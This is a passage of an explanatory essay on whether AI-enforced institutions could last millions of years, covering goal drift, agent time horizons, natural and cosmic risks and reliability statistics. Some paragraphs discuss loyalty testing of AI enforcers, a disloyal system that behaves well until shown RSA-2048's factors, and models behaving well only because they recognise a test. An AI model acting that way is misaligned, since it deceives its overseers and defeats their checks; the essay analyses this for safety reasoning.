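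A series of reasonable rulings can still end up far from the starting point. Suppose the founders would tolerate a certain shift in what "search" means, and each ruling moves the meaning by 1% of that amount. If the shifts go in random directions, it typically takes about 10,000 rulings to reach the limit. If they all go the same way, because the police keep asking for more power, it takes 100. The shifts add up only if each ruling builds on the last. The AGI could instead judge every case from the original text, but then people could no longer rely on earlier rulings, and the briefings would have to cover ever more history.

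Some founders would want their AGI to change its mind in response to good arguments, but the same procedures would suppress that too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider it possible that all institutions that think hard about philosophy would eventually reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. In that case, founders could preserve an arbitrary set of values only by forbidding some lines of thought. An institution could do this, and even incoherent values might last if it let nobody examine them. Halting all change would go further and remove most of the need for new rulings.

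### Votes and tests

Majority voting protects against drift that affects systems at random. If one judge in a hundred has drifted, a panel of three with independent errors has a drifted majority only about once in 3,400 cases. Voting doesn't protect against a briefing that tends to mislead everyone, and it can make a wrong verdict more likely. If a briefing has a 60% chance of misleading any one judge, a majority of 101 judges will be wrong 98% of the time. Copies of one original are especially vulnerable because they share its weaknesses.

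Retesting could find such a weakness before it mattered. Besides repeating the founders' simulated crises, an institution could expose a few copies to a disturbing new idea and check their loyalty before the others learned of it. The testers might pick up the same idea and drift too, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a few unaffected testers could still raise the alarm. With good tools for reading a system's internal computations, a tester could also detect a change in its goals without hearing the argument that caused it.

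Some situations are easy to recognise but practically impossible to stage. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A disloyal system could behave well until somebody showed it the factors, which it could check with a single multiplication. Testers who don't know the factors can't create that situation. Even when testers can stage a situation, inspection is less informative if the model recognises the test, because it may be behaving well only in response to the test.

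Today's models would be poor at some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill that judges of a constitution would need. AGI as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it would match humans at both tasks, so current models fall short of the systems in their argument.

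### How often agents fail during long tasks

There is more data on long tasks than on goal drift, and it can be compared directly with the bathtub curve. METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs.

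In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would take to do the task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant rate would follow if long tasks were chains of steps and an agent that failed at one step couldn't recover.

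Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model, which normally means that the hazard rate falls over time. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). The table compares the constant-rate and Weibull models for an agent with a shape parameter of 0.6.

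| Length of task | Success with a constant rate | Success with a falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| a hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| a tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 times the horizon | less than 10⁻³⁰ | 0.002% |

The falling failure rate implies higher success rates on very long tasks but lower ones on short tasks that must not fail. However, Hamilton found that METR's S-shaped curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the horizon for 99% success at a twentieth of the length METR's curve does, and the data don't show which is right.

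The curves may not describe what happens within a task. Just as a mixture of sound and flawed chips has a falling failure rate even if no chip improves, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling overall failure rate even if the agent fails at a constant rate within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so for most models the curve can't show which of the three is true.

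Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations, because a task's difficulty stays the same from run to run. For the five models with the longest horizons in METR's first data release, Zhao's analysis of repeated runs pointed to a rising hazard rate, the pattern of wear-out. But the analysis assumes that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own.

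Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it can fail. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger gap with chains of 48 and 96 steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain, so the later steps weren't harder in themselves.

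That last result supports the case for resets, since a fresh start removed the extra errors. But the reset required somebody to supply a correct value for step 24. Such a value is easy to check in arithmetic, while a briefing on three centuries of politics has no set of correct answers to check it against.

### From hours to millennia

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, it could do tasks of up to 23 minutes with 99% reliability. With a shape parameter of 0.6, that limit would fall to less than a minute and a half.

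If the doubling continued, the horizon would pass a million years in about eight and a half years. Such an extrapolation means little, since no human has completed a million-year task for comparison. Even within the measured range, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) warns that its estimates have historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

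Also, the time horizon measures competence, while goal drift is a change in what an agent is trying to do. An agent that makes a mistake in a long calculation is still trying to get the right answer, and an agent whose goal has drifted may carry out the new goal without error. A longer horizon is therefore good evidence that AI systems could do more of an arrangement's maintenance without help, but weak evidence that their goals would stay the same.

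To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that a constant drift rate is below one in a hundred million per year, testers would need about 300 million years of combined running time without a case of drift. They could run 100 million copies for three years each, but this would not detect drift that begins only after ten years of experience, just as testing new engines provides no data on old ones.

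Frequent resets would make short tests much more relevant. If operators reset every system after a week, no system would act on more than a week of its own experience, and 300 million years of running time would be about 16 billion week-long runs. Testers could then cover the systems' full age range, but not the situations that systems would face 100,000 years later or the briefings that systems would need to understand those situations. The 16 billion runs also wouldn't count as independent trials if they used identical copies in similar surroundings. Runs of hours or days can reveal drift that appears quickly under familiar conditions and put an upper limit on its rate there, but not under future conditions that nobody can yet describe.

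## Failure sources that maintenance cannot remove

Even if the AI systems enforcing an arrangement never drift from their goals and no shared defect ever disables all their copies, a natural disaster, an enemy or the limits of physics could still end the arrangement. It could also end because its own rules require it, or survive for ages with rules that were wrong from the start. The third premise of Forethought's argument, that a dominant institution could prevent others from disrupting it, addresses only some of these dangers.

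### Natural disasters

Toby Ord estimates the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. This includes human extinction and any collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That is one in a million per year, a hundred times the target rate for a 99% chance of lasting a million years. If the rate applied to an AI-enforced arrangement, it would have a 37% chance of lasting that long.

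In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord argues that the natural risk of human extinction must be below 1% per century. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and at a 1% risk per century the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to calculate several upper limits. At a constant hazard rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, humans would have had a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

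These limits also cover natural dangers that nobody has identified. This is useful because scientists are still discovering new risks, and learned only in the 1960s that a large asteroid may have hit the Earth (*Summary of The Precipice*). The past could look too safe because only the descendants of survivors can study the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this effect would at most double the limits if the ability to do science arose through a single chance event. The bias could be severe if that ability always took nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they consider this implausible.

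Some of the worst disasters happen more than once every hundred million years. *Extinction of the human species* reports that flood basalts, lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, occur about every 20 to 30 million years. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago. An arrangement meant to meet the target therefore has to survive most such events.

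In a Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI systems could survive most natural catastrophes. Asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global catastrophes mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight for years and kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. They also can't catch biological diseases, and sites on every continent would protect them from local destruction. A large enough object could melt the Earth's surface and destroy every site, but such impacts are much rarer, and future technology could probably deflect asteroids.

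But the record of human survival doesn't cover dangers that affect computers and not people. A solar storm that burned out electrical transformers around the world would not have harmed Stone Age hunters, so their survival isn't evidence that such storms are rare. The machines would also need spare parts during the years without power. In the earlier example of a system with 1,000 parts, half failed within five years of the last replacement.

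The Sun limits how long any arrangement that stays on Earth can last. All complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years, and the Sun will consume the planet in seven or eight billion. Forethought suggests that settling a few nearby solar systems would be enough to escape this limit. Messages between them would take years, so each site would have to handle emergencies alone and settle any differences with the others later, using a procedure fixed in advance.

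### Opponents of a dominant institution

In the dominant institution that Forethought's paper assumes, loyal AI systems would do all the essential work, so a general strike would not endanger the institution. Its opponents would have to take harmful action, which the institution could watch for.

In the extreme case, a separate AI system would watch each person at all times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022, eight GPUs cost about $10 an hour and together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After two decades at the slow end of that range, the cost would be about $20 trillion a year.

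They consider this far more surveillance than the institution would need to prevent dangerous weapons, rival powers and unauthorised departures into space. The population could still change the institution's policies by voting, if the founders allowed that.

Watching AI systems would be harder than watching people, because a loyal system might not understand what a much more capable one was doing. The institution might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the institution to learn from each mistake it notices, but it can learn only from mistakes it survives. No such institution has existed, so there are no records from which to estimate how often its opponents would succeed.

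### Rival powers

Dominance also supports the second premise, about keeping AI systems' goals stable. A country with strong rivals would risk defeat if it checked its AI systems with slow, expensive methods, halted new technology or spent heavily on backups. Its AI systems might therefore be less reliable, as well as more exposed to attack.

War is the most obvious danger. Suppose that any two powers have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of fighting a war that destroys one of them. Five powers form ten pairs, so the hazard rate for such a war would be 1 in 1,000 per year. To meet the target of 1 in 100 million, each pair's risk would have to be below 1 in 1 billion per year.

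In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how rivals could nevertheless coexist indefinitely under "defense-dominance", where defending territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until new weapons overcame them. If there were eventually no new weapons left to invent, however, the last advantage could be permanent. MacAskill thinks this could happen once people settle space, if star systems prove very easy to defend. Whoever first claimed or bought each system might then keep it forever.

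Under those conditions, each power could preserve its own constitution, but a worldwide rule, such as a ban on certain weapons, would need an AI-enforced treaty among all the powers. Nobody yet knows how to verify such a treaty reliably, or whether defenders will have the advantage in space.

### Alien civilisations

An institution that dominated Earth might still meet more powerful aliens. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is the most likely way for an otherwise stable arrangement to be disrupted over billions or trillions of years. MacAskill guesses in Forethought's essay that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have around a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe.

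The hazard rate from aliens would be very small for the next few million years and higher later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models suggesting that, even under assumptions favourable to alien life, humans or their successors won't see another civilisation for billions of years. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled those galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

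The outcome of an earlier meeting would depend on whether an attacker could capture or destroy a well-defended star system. An institution could fortify its territory in advance, but it couldn't test its defences against an enemy whose technology it had never seen.

### The energy cost of correcting errors

All the repairs and corrections in an arrangement use energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

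E = k · T · ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. According to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and today's computers use about a billion times more.

A computer can in principle carry out most steps of a computation reversibly, without erasing anything. Error correction is an exception, because the corrector has to record which bits are wrong and erase that record before it can reuse the memory. *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026) applies this to quantum computers, where the amount of information in the record sets the minimum energy for each round of correction.

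Checking a few important files takes very little energy. Finnveden's plan for preserving a petabyte for a billion years stores 2 × 10¹⁷ bits. If each daily check erased one bit for every bit stored, the minimum energy for the whole billion years would be about 210 million joules, roughly the energy in six litres of petrol. Even if the checks used a billion times that minimum, they would draw only about 7 watts.

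Greater accuracy also takes little extra energy, up to a point. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a model computer whose error rate falls exponentially as it uses more energy. Each tenfold reduction in errors therefore takes about the same amount of extra energy, but eliminating errors completely would take an infinite amount.

Over extremely long periods, the energy needed for corrections limits how many can be made. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the radiation filling space will cool to about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero in 1.4 trillion years and then stop cooling. Because the temperature never reaches absolute zero, each correction will always use some energy, and a civilisation with finite resources can make only a finite number. It can't avoid corrections by doing nothing, because its equipment would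 still slowly decay, and over 10⁶⁵ years even solid matter flows like a liquid.

Sandberg and colleagues proposed that a civilisation should save its energy for this colder era, when each joule could power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) disagree in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, the gap between a system's present disorder and the maximum it could have. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any background temperature, so waiting brings no benefit until the civilisation has used up all the negentropy within its reach.

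The two papers differ on when to spend the resources, but in both, a civilisation can eventually run out of them. This limit is more like a deadline than a hazard rate. Halving an arrangement's energy use would roughly double the time its stores lasted, but wouldn't make them last forever.

### Events outside current theory

In 2023, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote that, to their knowledge, standard cosmology predicted no event that would disrupt the whole universe. Newer observations have made this less certain. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the conventional view is still that the universe will expand forever, but that some data suggest a remote possibility that it will stop expanding and collapse in a "Big Crunch".

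The hints come from measurements suggesting that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, may have weakened recently. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one model of this weakening and found a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually collapse. This holds only if the model and its starting assumptions are correct, and the model's best fit to the data is among the 6.2% of cases without a collapse. With the first year of data from DESI, a large galaxy survey, the evidence for weakening depended heavily on 194 nearby supernovae, but with three years of data it no longer needs supernovae.

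Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, used a different model, whose best fit puts the collapse about 20 billion years from now. A collapse then would not affect an arrangement meant to last a million years, but would make a trillion-year one impossible.

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a chance event could tip one spot into a lower state at any time, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) gives a rate for this process, called vacuum decay, of about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in a cube of space about three billion light-years on a side.

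That number is based on the assumption that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds at energies far beyond any experiment. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that, under this theory, whether the vacuum can decay depends on the exact mass of one particle, the top quark, and that undiscovered particles could change the answer. In an expert survey, *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), many of the 20 respondents said that nobody can give a firm probability that the vacuum is unstable. The chance that the theory is wrong is surely far greater than 10⁻⁸⁷¹, so the calculated rate is a poor guide to the actual risk.

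### Endings that the founders allowed

Forethought's paper claims that an institution could pursue its values until something external stops it, or "until the values in question imply that they should stop". For example, a disarmament treaty might expire once the last weapon is gone.

The arrangement could also end in ways that would surprise its founders. Suppose a constitution forbids cruelty to any conscious being, and its AI enforcers depend on frequent resets to keep their goals stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that resetting human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also matter morally. If the enforcers concluded that they were conscious and that the resets harmed them, the constitution might require them to stop the resets or even dissolve the arrangement.

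People with the power to amend an arrangement could also end it. Suppose voters hold a referendum every ten years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time that they repeal the constitution. The arrangement would end at an average rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, 10,000 times the target, even if all its machines worked perfectly. Under the definition used here, such a repeal isn't a failure, because it would follow a procedure that the founders allowed. Anyone quoting a survival probability for such an arrangement should say whether a lawful repeal counts against it.

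Removing the power to amend would bring this rate to zero, but some arrangements could last even if that power remained. MacAskill points out that rulers may be free to change a society but never want to. A dictator could give up power or change their mind, but might seldom hear an opposing view.

The definition becomes harder to apply if a government can shape what voters want. MacAskill expects future technology to let people choose the preferences of new AI systems, and probably of their own children. A government could then hold every required election and win them all because it had designed the voters to approve of it. The founders would probably call this a failure, but the enforcers would only recognise it as one if the constitution protected how voters form their opinions as well as their right to vote.

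### A wrong rule that works as designed

Suppose the founders ban the release of any engineered organism to prevent artificial plagues. Eighty years later, a fungus is destroying the world's wheat, and only an engineered variety can resist it. The enforcers understand the ban perfectly and stop farmers from planting the new wheat. An error-correcting code finds no damaged bits, and the reloaded original AGI agrees with the working systems. If one enforcer let farmers plant the wheat, the others would treat that enforcer as faulty and reset it.

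Repair can't remove such a mistake, because the reference copy contains it. An AGI that had discussed the ban's purpose with the founders might allow the wheat. But knowing the purpose wouldn't help if the purpose itself was bad. The US Constitution of 1787 required that people who escaped slavery by fleeing to another state be returned. An AGI that faithfully enforced this requirement would have kept returning them until three-quarters of the states agreed to an amendment.

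Societies sometimes correct such mistakes when new generations reject their parents' views. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances mainly as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. Rulers who never died, or who designed their successors to share their values, would remove this source of correction, and better maintenance of their regime would make its founders' mistakes last longer.

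The founders could reduce this risk by locking in very few rules at first and adding more only as they became more confident. They could also design the arrangement to resist all but a few approved kinds of change, such as those that result from a vote or long moral reflection. But any process for correcting bad rules could also be used to repeal good ones, and opponents could try to take control of it.

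### What could be reduced

The table lists these sources of failure, along with the two kinds of ending that may not count as failures.

| Source | What reduces it | Cost | Remaining rate | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | dispersed sites, energy that doesn't depend on sunlight | spare plants and parts | bounded for people, unknown for AI hardware | reducible |
| The ageing Sun | settling other solar systems | new technology, slow communication | estimated date | avoidable |
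| Internal opponents | surveillance, control of weapons | money, privacy and freedom | unknown | reducible if the institution stays dominant |
| Rival powers | strong defences, treaties that each side can verify | military spending, intrusive inspection | unknown | not yet known how to remove |
| Aliens | fortified territory | resources, perhaps for no benefit | unknown, probably tiny for millions of years | not yet known how to remove |
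| End of usable energy | lower consumption | less activity | bounded by finite resources | irreducible in principle |
| Cosmic collapse or vacuum decay | nothing known | none | estimated only within particular theories | perhaps irreducible in principle |
| Deliberate ending | fewer ways to amend | mistakes become harder to correct | unknown | removable |
| Wrong rules | a gradual start, ways to amend | more openings for opponents | unknown | not yet known how to remove |

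According to well-established physics, only the end of usable energy is irreducible in principle, and it is too distant to matter much for a million-year arrangement. No known law of nature prevents people from finding a reliable defence against rivals or a way to write rules that never need correcting, but such solutions may not exist, and nobody can yet say how low these risks could go. Opponents, rivals and wrong rules could all cause trouble in the first century, and there is no long record or tested theory from which to calculate a rate for any of them.

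## Whether the total failure rate could stay near zero without end

The arrangement's residual hazard is the total hazard rate from all the sources that remain after all feasible maintenance. An arrangement can last forever only if this rate keeps falling fast enough. At any constant rate, however low, the survival probability eventually drops to practically nothing, as in the earlier example of a billion years at one in a million per year.

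### How fast the rate must fall

The chance of surviving to age t is exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, so the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if H(t) never exceeds some finite limit. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) expresses the same condition in yearly steps. The chance of surviving each year must rise towards 100% quickly enough that the product of all the yearly chances is above zero.

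Suppose an arrangement has survived ten years and now has a hazard rate of 1% per year. The table shows its chances of surviving from then on if the rate stays constant or falls in proportion to 1/t or 1/t².

| Hazard rate | Reaching 1,000 years | Reaching 1 million years | Reaching 1 billion years | Lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.005% | practically none | practically none | 0 |
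| falls as 1/t | 63% | 32% | 16% | 0 |
| falls as 1/t² | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the arrangement's hazard rate falls as 1/t, it is only one in ten million per year at the age of a million years, and still falling. But each tenfold increase in age adds 0.23 to the cumulative hazard, which reduces the survival probability by about a fifth. If the rate falls as 1/t², all the hazard after the tenth year adds up to only 0.1.

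A falling hazard rate doesn't guarantee that a system will survive forever. In Weibull curves with a shape parameter below 1, for example, the rate falls more slowly than 1/t, so every system that follows one of these curves eventually fails.

Hazard rates add up, so whether a system can last forever depends on the source of failure whose rate falls most slowly. If one source stays constant at one in a trillion per year, the chance of lasting forever is zero, even if every other source disappears.

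### Lock-in escape velocity

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how rulers could turn a short hold on power into a permanent one. Suppose the leaders of a world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can stay another 20, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders can also lock in more over time, starting with their own hold on power and later adding specific laws.

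Later gains in stability might take fewer resources than early ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that some of the resources needed for stability are largely fixed, such as those for setting up central enforcement of treaties and continuous vetting of important AI systems. Once a society has committed these resources, it might become several orders of magnitude more stable with little further effort, although other resource needs could rise.

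MacAskill doesn't say how likely each step must be to succeed. The table uses an assumed 5% chance of failure in the first period and shows three ways that chance could change in later periods. The 17th period ends after 1.3 million years and the 27th after 1.3 billion.

| Chance of failure in each period | Surviving 17 periods | Surviving 27 periods | Lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 5% | 42% | 25% | 0 |
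| falls by a tenth each time | 65% | 62% | 60% |
| halves each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before. If the chance of failure in each period stays at 5%, the hazard rate falls as 1/t, because the same risk is spread over twice as much time. Securing ever longer periods is then not enough, and the regime eventually falls. If the chance halves with each period, the hazard rate falls as 1/t², and the total risk over an endless future is only about twice that of the first period.

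Rulers who learned from experience might well reduce the chance of failure from one period to the next, but later periods could bring new dangers. The 27th period lasts about 670 million years, and before it ends the Earth may no longer support complex life. Even a regime that governed the Earth very well would then survive only if it had also learned to live elsewhere.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use similar arithmetic to argue that some lock-in is likely. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. It will stay there forever only if the yearly hazards of leaving add up to a finite total.

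### Slowly growing redundancy

Founders could meet the condition for the loss of stored copies by adding copies slowly. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved that the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time, provided that the copies fail independently and somebody replaces each lost one.

Under the n-copy formula, if each copy fails once in ten years and takes a week to replace, every extra copy divides the hazard rate by at least 400. If the founders add a copy each time the system's age grows a hundredfold, each stage lasts about a hundred times as long as the one before, but its hazard rate is more than 400 times lower, so the risk of failure per stage shrinks.

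| Age of the system | Copies | Chance of losing every copy during this stage |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10,000 years | 4 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | 5 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 1 million to 100 million years | 6 | 1 in 640,000 |
| 100 million to 10 billion years | 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |

The total chance of ever losing every copy, summed over infinitely many stages, is about 1 in 27,000. On this schedule, the system would not need its 53rd copy until it was 10¹⁰⁰ years old. But if the founders waited for the system's age to grow a thousandfold before adding each copy, the risk per stage would grow and the system would eventually lose every copy.

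If the copies become more reliable over time, the founders need even fewer of them. Sandberg and Armstrong note that when a single copy's hazard rate falls as 1/t, one backup is enough to give a chance of lasting forever. The rate of losing both copies together depends on the square of the individual rate, so it falls as 1/t².

Extra copies don't reduce a fixed hazard that they all share, as with the beta factor, so that hazard would eventually end the system. Eubanks's example is a giant comet hitting the planet. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice.

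Some shared risks come from the maintenance itself, such as a fault in the program that detects and replaces lost copies. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several such programs independently, slowly adding more, and having a higher-level system replace faulty ones. External risks would still need other defences. Growth must also stop eventually, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much matter anyone can reach.

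### What a clean record can show

Even if the hazard rate were falling fast enough, the founders would need a way to know. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of seeing no failure in T years is exp(−hT), which drops below 5% when hT exceeds 3. After T years without failure, an observer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. After a century without failure, this limit is 3% per year. At that rate, the chance of lasting another thousand years would be about one in ten trillion.

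Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a US rate of about one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a type of self-driving car is no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A large fleet can cover that distance in a reasonable time, but a single worldwide arrangement gains only one year of experience per year.

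Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much confidence engineers can justify in software that must almost never fail. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. A safety processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in 10¹² hours, which is close to the target of one in a hundred million per year. Engineers already write such numbers into specifications, but they can't test any product long enough to show that it meets them.

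Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should conclude who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ years without failure, the chance of surviving a further t years is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Under this formula, an arrangement with a clean record of 100 years would have a 50% chance of lasting another century, 9% of lasting another thousand years and 0.01% of lasting another million. A clean record of any length, on its own, supports only even odds that the arrangement will last that long again. The implied hazard rate is 1/(t₀ + t), where t₀ is the length of the record and t is the time since then. This rate falls too slowly for the arrangement to have any chance of lasting forever.

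### Confidence from other sources

Stronger confidence has to come from what people knew before the record began. They may know that the same method has always worked before, but this helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n successes in n attempts, again for an observer with no prior opinion. The first AI-enforced arrangement would therefore have a 50% chance of success, and the eleventh would have a 92% chance if the first ten had all succeeded.

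Mathematical proof can give far more certainty, but it applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings. Founders might prove that their enforcers' software follows a formal version of the constitution. They would still need other evidence that this version matches what they meant and that the description of the surroundings leaves out nothing important.

Simulation has a similar limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier paper and note that faster computers now allow very extensive simulated testing. The doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted.

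Evidence that a design has no dangerous faults at all is especially valuable. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of n flights without a software failure as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that the software is fault-free and q is the chance of failure per flight if it isn't. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the total never drops below p. If founders could justify 90% confidence that their design had no fatal flaw, design flaws could never push their estimate of its survival below 90%, even over an endless future. Natural disasters and attacks would still add hazards of their own.

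According to Rushby and colleagues, this reasoning explains how aircraft certification works. Test flights can't show that a new aircraft type will be safe for its whole life, but together with confidence in the software, they can justify flying a small fleet for the first six months. That experience then helps justify flying a larger fleet for the next six. Bishop and colleagues worked out how strong the initial confidence must be for a 95% chance that the next period will also be free of accidents.

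| Length of the next stretch, compared with the record so far | Initial confidence needed that the failure rate is zero |
|---|---|
| a fifth as long | 50% |
| equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

In MacAskill's scenario, each new period is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so the rulers would need to start with 82% confidence. The record provides almost no evidence about periods 100 times its length. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change, but the rulers keep changing their regime to strengthen it. They could use the old record only if they showed that the changes had not made the regime less safe.

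The argument for a very low failure rate may be wrong. Strigini (2025) describes an argument that a system fails once in ten million missions. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is one in a hundred, the overall chance of failure per mission is about one in a thousand. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of badly wrong safety assessments. If an arrangement supposedly has a 99% chance of lasting a million years, a 10% chance that the reasoning is fatally mistaken reduces that figure to 89%.

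### Learning from failures

Engineers can also make a system safer by repairing the faults that its failures reveal. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, calculated how quickly this reduces the failure rate. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ is still undiscovered after time t with probability exp(−λt), so on average it contributes λ · exp(−λt) to the failure rate. This contribution is largest when λ equals 1/t. Faults that cause more frequent failures have probably been found already, and rarer ones hardly matter yet. A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

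N / (e · t), with e ≈ 2.718.

This limit falls only as 1/t, but the total number of failures is still finite. If engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, N faults can cause at most N failures, however long the program runs. Suppose an arrangement starts with 100 faults and each causes one failure. The arrangement has a 37% chance of surviving all 100 failures if each has a 1% chance of being fatal, and a 90% chance if each has a 0.1% chance.

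However, the number of faults must stay finite. If changes to the arrangement introduce one new fault every ten years, and each eventually causes a failure, failures will average 0.1 per year for as long as the changes continue. If each failure has a 0.1% chance of being fatal, the hazard rate stays at one in 10,000 per year. Repairs can add faults too. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn that attempts to remove defects from systems based on machine learning might make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

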